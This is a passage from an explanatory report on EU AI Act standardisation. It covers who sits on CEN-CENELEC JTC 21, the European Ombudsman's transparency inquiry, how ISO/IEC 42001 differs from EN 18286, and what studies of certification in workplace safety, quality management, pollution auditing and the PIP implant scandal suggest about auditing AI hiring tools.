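The argument is legally plausible, but it lets people demand a free copy of the human-oversight standard only once its wording is settled and cited. DIN was charging more than €100 for the full draft while comments could still change it. The October 2026 proposal would create free repositories for standards developed under EU law, but making cited standards free to read would not by itself give people free access to drafts during the comment period.

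### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, started the dispute over minutes and members. In *Bias baked in* (2025), it identified 143 members of JTC 21 and linked 55% of them to companies or consultancies. The group had to work out the affiliations itself because JTC 21's platform, which requires a login, shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Under a code of conduct, participants also must not identify other attendees or their employers when they use information from outside the official minutes.

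The European Commission's evidence seems to contradict the count. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts.

Both majorities could be real, depending on how self-employed consultants are classified. A committee of 100 people might have 40 members from companies, 20 self-employed consultants, and 40 members from universities, public authorities and civil society. Business then has a 60% majority if the consultants are counted with it, and a 40% minority if they are counted as independents. Outsiders can't tell whether this explains the difference, because the questionnaire results are on the same closed platform. It is also unclear how many members answered.

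The consultants' client lists would settle the matter, and Corporate Europe Observatory asked for them. A consultant who advises hospitals on patients' rights may have the same job title as one whose main client sells hiring software.

Even a perfect count wouldn't measure influence, because national bodies cast the votes and much depends on who has time to write the text that everyone else comments on. A large company can pay someone to do this full time. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not only on AI, and JTC 21 alone has dozens of documents in development.

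Organisations outside industry have nevertheless gained significant roles in the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, which it founded with Small Business Standards in January 2023. ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental coalition ECOS mostly monitors the work. Equinet, 5Rights and Algorithm Audit also take part. ETUC's presence is particularly relevant to human review, because a recruiter who has 400 files to check is both a safeguard for applicants and a worker with too much to do.

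The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that writing these standards takes technical expertise, much of which is in companies, and that companies are their main users. That is reasonable but incomplete. A provider knows better than anyone how its tool fails on two-column CVs, but it also has an interest in a standard that makes the recruiter responsible for noticing those failures.

Consumer groups therefore want to limit what such a committee may decide. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objects to leaving matters such as the definition of fundamental rights or ethical values to standards, and wants to reduce standards bodies' room to interpret the law. Such limits would work better for some parts of the AI Act than for others. Parliament could set the minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch in a few sectors,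 but it could hardly specify how to plant them.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups, with published affiliations, declarations of interests and public minutes.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that JTC 21 would have to make broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones. She also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it "is not responsible for the content" that standards bodies produce, which seemed hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*.

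The European Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and assessing the result, but said it had no power to interfere in technical content that meets the law. On expert-group rules, it argued that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and much of the expertise with them.

This is a good argument against excluding people, but a weak reason not to name them. The Commission could leave providers on the committee and still press for a public list of their employers and clients. On publication, it said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. A list of affiliations seems unlikely to reduce sales of standards, although free drafts might.

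The Commission also said it had nothing to release, because the department concerned held no documents showing experts' affiliations and didn't receive minutes directly. Yet five officials in its AI unit can log in to JTC 21's folders. Whether the Commission "holds" a document that its officials can open but haven't downloaded is a legal question, but either way the refusal leaves outsiders without access to it.

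By April 2026 Anjinho was satisfied on several points, but not on transparency. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court of Justice had taken no position on whether the public interest might also justify releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss the legal means the Commission has to demand more openness.

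In a decision dated 25 November 2026, which her office announced two days later, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

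Both sides can claim some support from this. But the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private standards bodies, and its finding concerns the Commission's conduct. It doesn't establish that JTC 21 is balanced, nor does the campaigners' count establish that industry wrote the drafts to suit itself. A comparison of successive drafts would provide better evidence, because it could show whose comments the committee accepted and whether the requirements became weaker, but the necessary documents are still not public.

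### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for Article 17 of the AI Act because it found that the two texts differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and the purpose of their management systems. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, typically on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. If the tool used by the hospital in the earlier examples wrongly rejects a suitable billing clerk, the hospital loses little because it has other applicants. Her rejection is therefore a small risk to the hospital's objectives, even though she loses a job. The Joint Research Centre has similarly criticised international work on AI risk management for focusing too much on organisations and too little on the people a system affects.

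| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | SC 42, the international committee | JTC 21, the European committee |
| Intended for | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers who must comply with the AI Act |
| Starting point | The organisation's own objectives and risks | The Act's requirements, including protection of health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Status under the AI Act | None | Supports Article 17; cited in October 2026 |
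| What an audit mainly examines | The organisation's procedures | The organisation's procedures |

The contrast is less sharp than it appears in the table. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess an AI system's possible consequences for individuals and society, so a conscientious company could use it to protect applicants, although EN 18286 depends less on the company being conscientious.

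An auditor who visits the provider of a hiring tool can ask for its testing procedure, check that staff followed it, and look at a sample of records. If the procedure calls for tests on 500 CVs and the records show 500 tests, the provider passes that part of the audit. The auditor may never notice that all 500 CVs had a single-column layout. A careful auditor would ask how the provider chose the CVs, but a buyer can't tell from the certificate whether anyone asked.

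A certificate may also cover only one office or one product line, because ISO's management standards let an organisation define the scope of its own system. A hospital that sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a supplier's website should check whether the certificate covers the team that built the hiring tool, and should still ask for the tool's error rates.

### What certification changed in other fields

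Good procedures might still lead to better products. Older management standards offer some evidence, but certified companies are hard to compare with others because they choose to be certified, and those that already care about safety may be the first to apply.

The following invented figures show the problem.

| Injuries per 100 workers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that obtained a certificate | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
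| Factories that did not | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

After certification, the certified factories have 1.5 fewer injuries per 100 workers than the uncertified ones, but they already had 1.0 fewer beforehand. If both groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace, certification prevented only 0.5 injuries per 100 workers, a third of the difference a certification company could advertise.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) tried to separate the effect of certification from the tendency of safer workplaces to seek it. They linked certification records for OHSAS 18001, a workplace-safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced, to injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but injuries and illnesses also fell by about 20% after certification, relative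 to comparable workplaces.

That is a substantial benefit if certification caused it. But a determined new safety manager might apply for a certificate and separately reduce injuries in the same year, and no comparison of this kind can completely rule that out. The injury figures also come from employers, who may record injuries differently once they have a certificate to keep.

The results for ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, were more mixed. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were more likely to survive, and the survivors grew faster and raised wages more. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The standard was a weak way to protect workers from accidents, which is roughly what one would expect because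 it is about satisfying customers.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much depends on the auditor, which neither of these studies does. Factories there had to have their pollution audited, and each normally chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how the researchers changed this for some factories, which they picked at random to avoid self-selection. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements.

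Under the normal system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was above it. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories then reduced their pollution. The law and the emission limits were the same in both groups, so the improvement came about because auditors no longer had a reason to please the factory.

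Most providers of high-risk AI systems will assess their own compliance. Those that seek an EN 18286 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will usually choose and pay their auditor, as factories in Gujarat used to do with their environmental auditors.

### Breast implants with a certified quality system

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which made silicone breast implants and sold them around the world, shows how badly this can go wrong. EU law at the time required an outside body to approve PIP's quality system before it could sell the implants, and PIP chose the German certification company TÜV Rheinland.

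TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, which gave the company time to hide evidence that it was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, by which time about 300,000 women had received PIP implants. A French court later sent the company's founder to prison.

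The purchase records alone might have exposed PIP, since they would have shown that it was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it made. But in 2017, in a German patient's case against TÜV Rheinland, the Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. Courts in Germany and France have since reached different conclusions about TÜV Rheinland's liability.

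The PIP case shows that a certifier can follow the rules, find the procedures in order and still miss a defect in what matters most to the patient. It can't show how often certified quality systems fail, because PIP committed fraud and most companies don't. In response to the case, EU medical device law now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

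### What this implies for AI

No study appears to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI systems safer or their human reviewers more attentive. The standard was published only in December 2023, and few companies publish the error rates needed for a comparison. Predictions about its effects have to rely on evidence from the other fields, which differ from AI in important ways.

Workplace-safety systems improve when companies record accidents and fix their causes. The same approach could work for an AI system whose mistakes people notice, such as one that misreads an X-ray and is contradicted by a later scan. Wrong rejections by a hiring tool mostly go unnoticed, so even a provider with an excellent complaints procedure may receive no complaints. The 20% fall in injuries is therefore a poor guide to what a certificate would achieve in recruitment, unless the provider also looks for errors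 that nobody reports.

Sampling should be easier than it was with implants, because testing an implant destroys it, whereas an assessor can run a copy of the hiring tool thousands of times. The assessor should test the version that a customer actually uses, not one the provider has prepared for the visit, and choose the CVs without telling the provider in advance. During the same visit, the assessor could plant errors to test whether human reviewers catch them. It would also help if providers paid into a common fund that assigned assessors at random, as in Gujarat, and a second assessor repeated a few of the tests.

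The AI Act may also make the effect easier to measure than it was under the older standards. Companies chose whether to adopt ISO 9001, but from December 2027 every provider of a high-risk hiring tool sold in the EU must have a quality management system. Researchers could compare these tools with similar software outside the high-risk rules to see whether error rates, and the share of errors that reviewers catch, diverge after that date. They would need figures from before the rules apply, so someone would have to start collecting them in 2027 at the latest.
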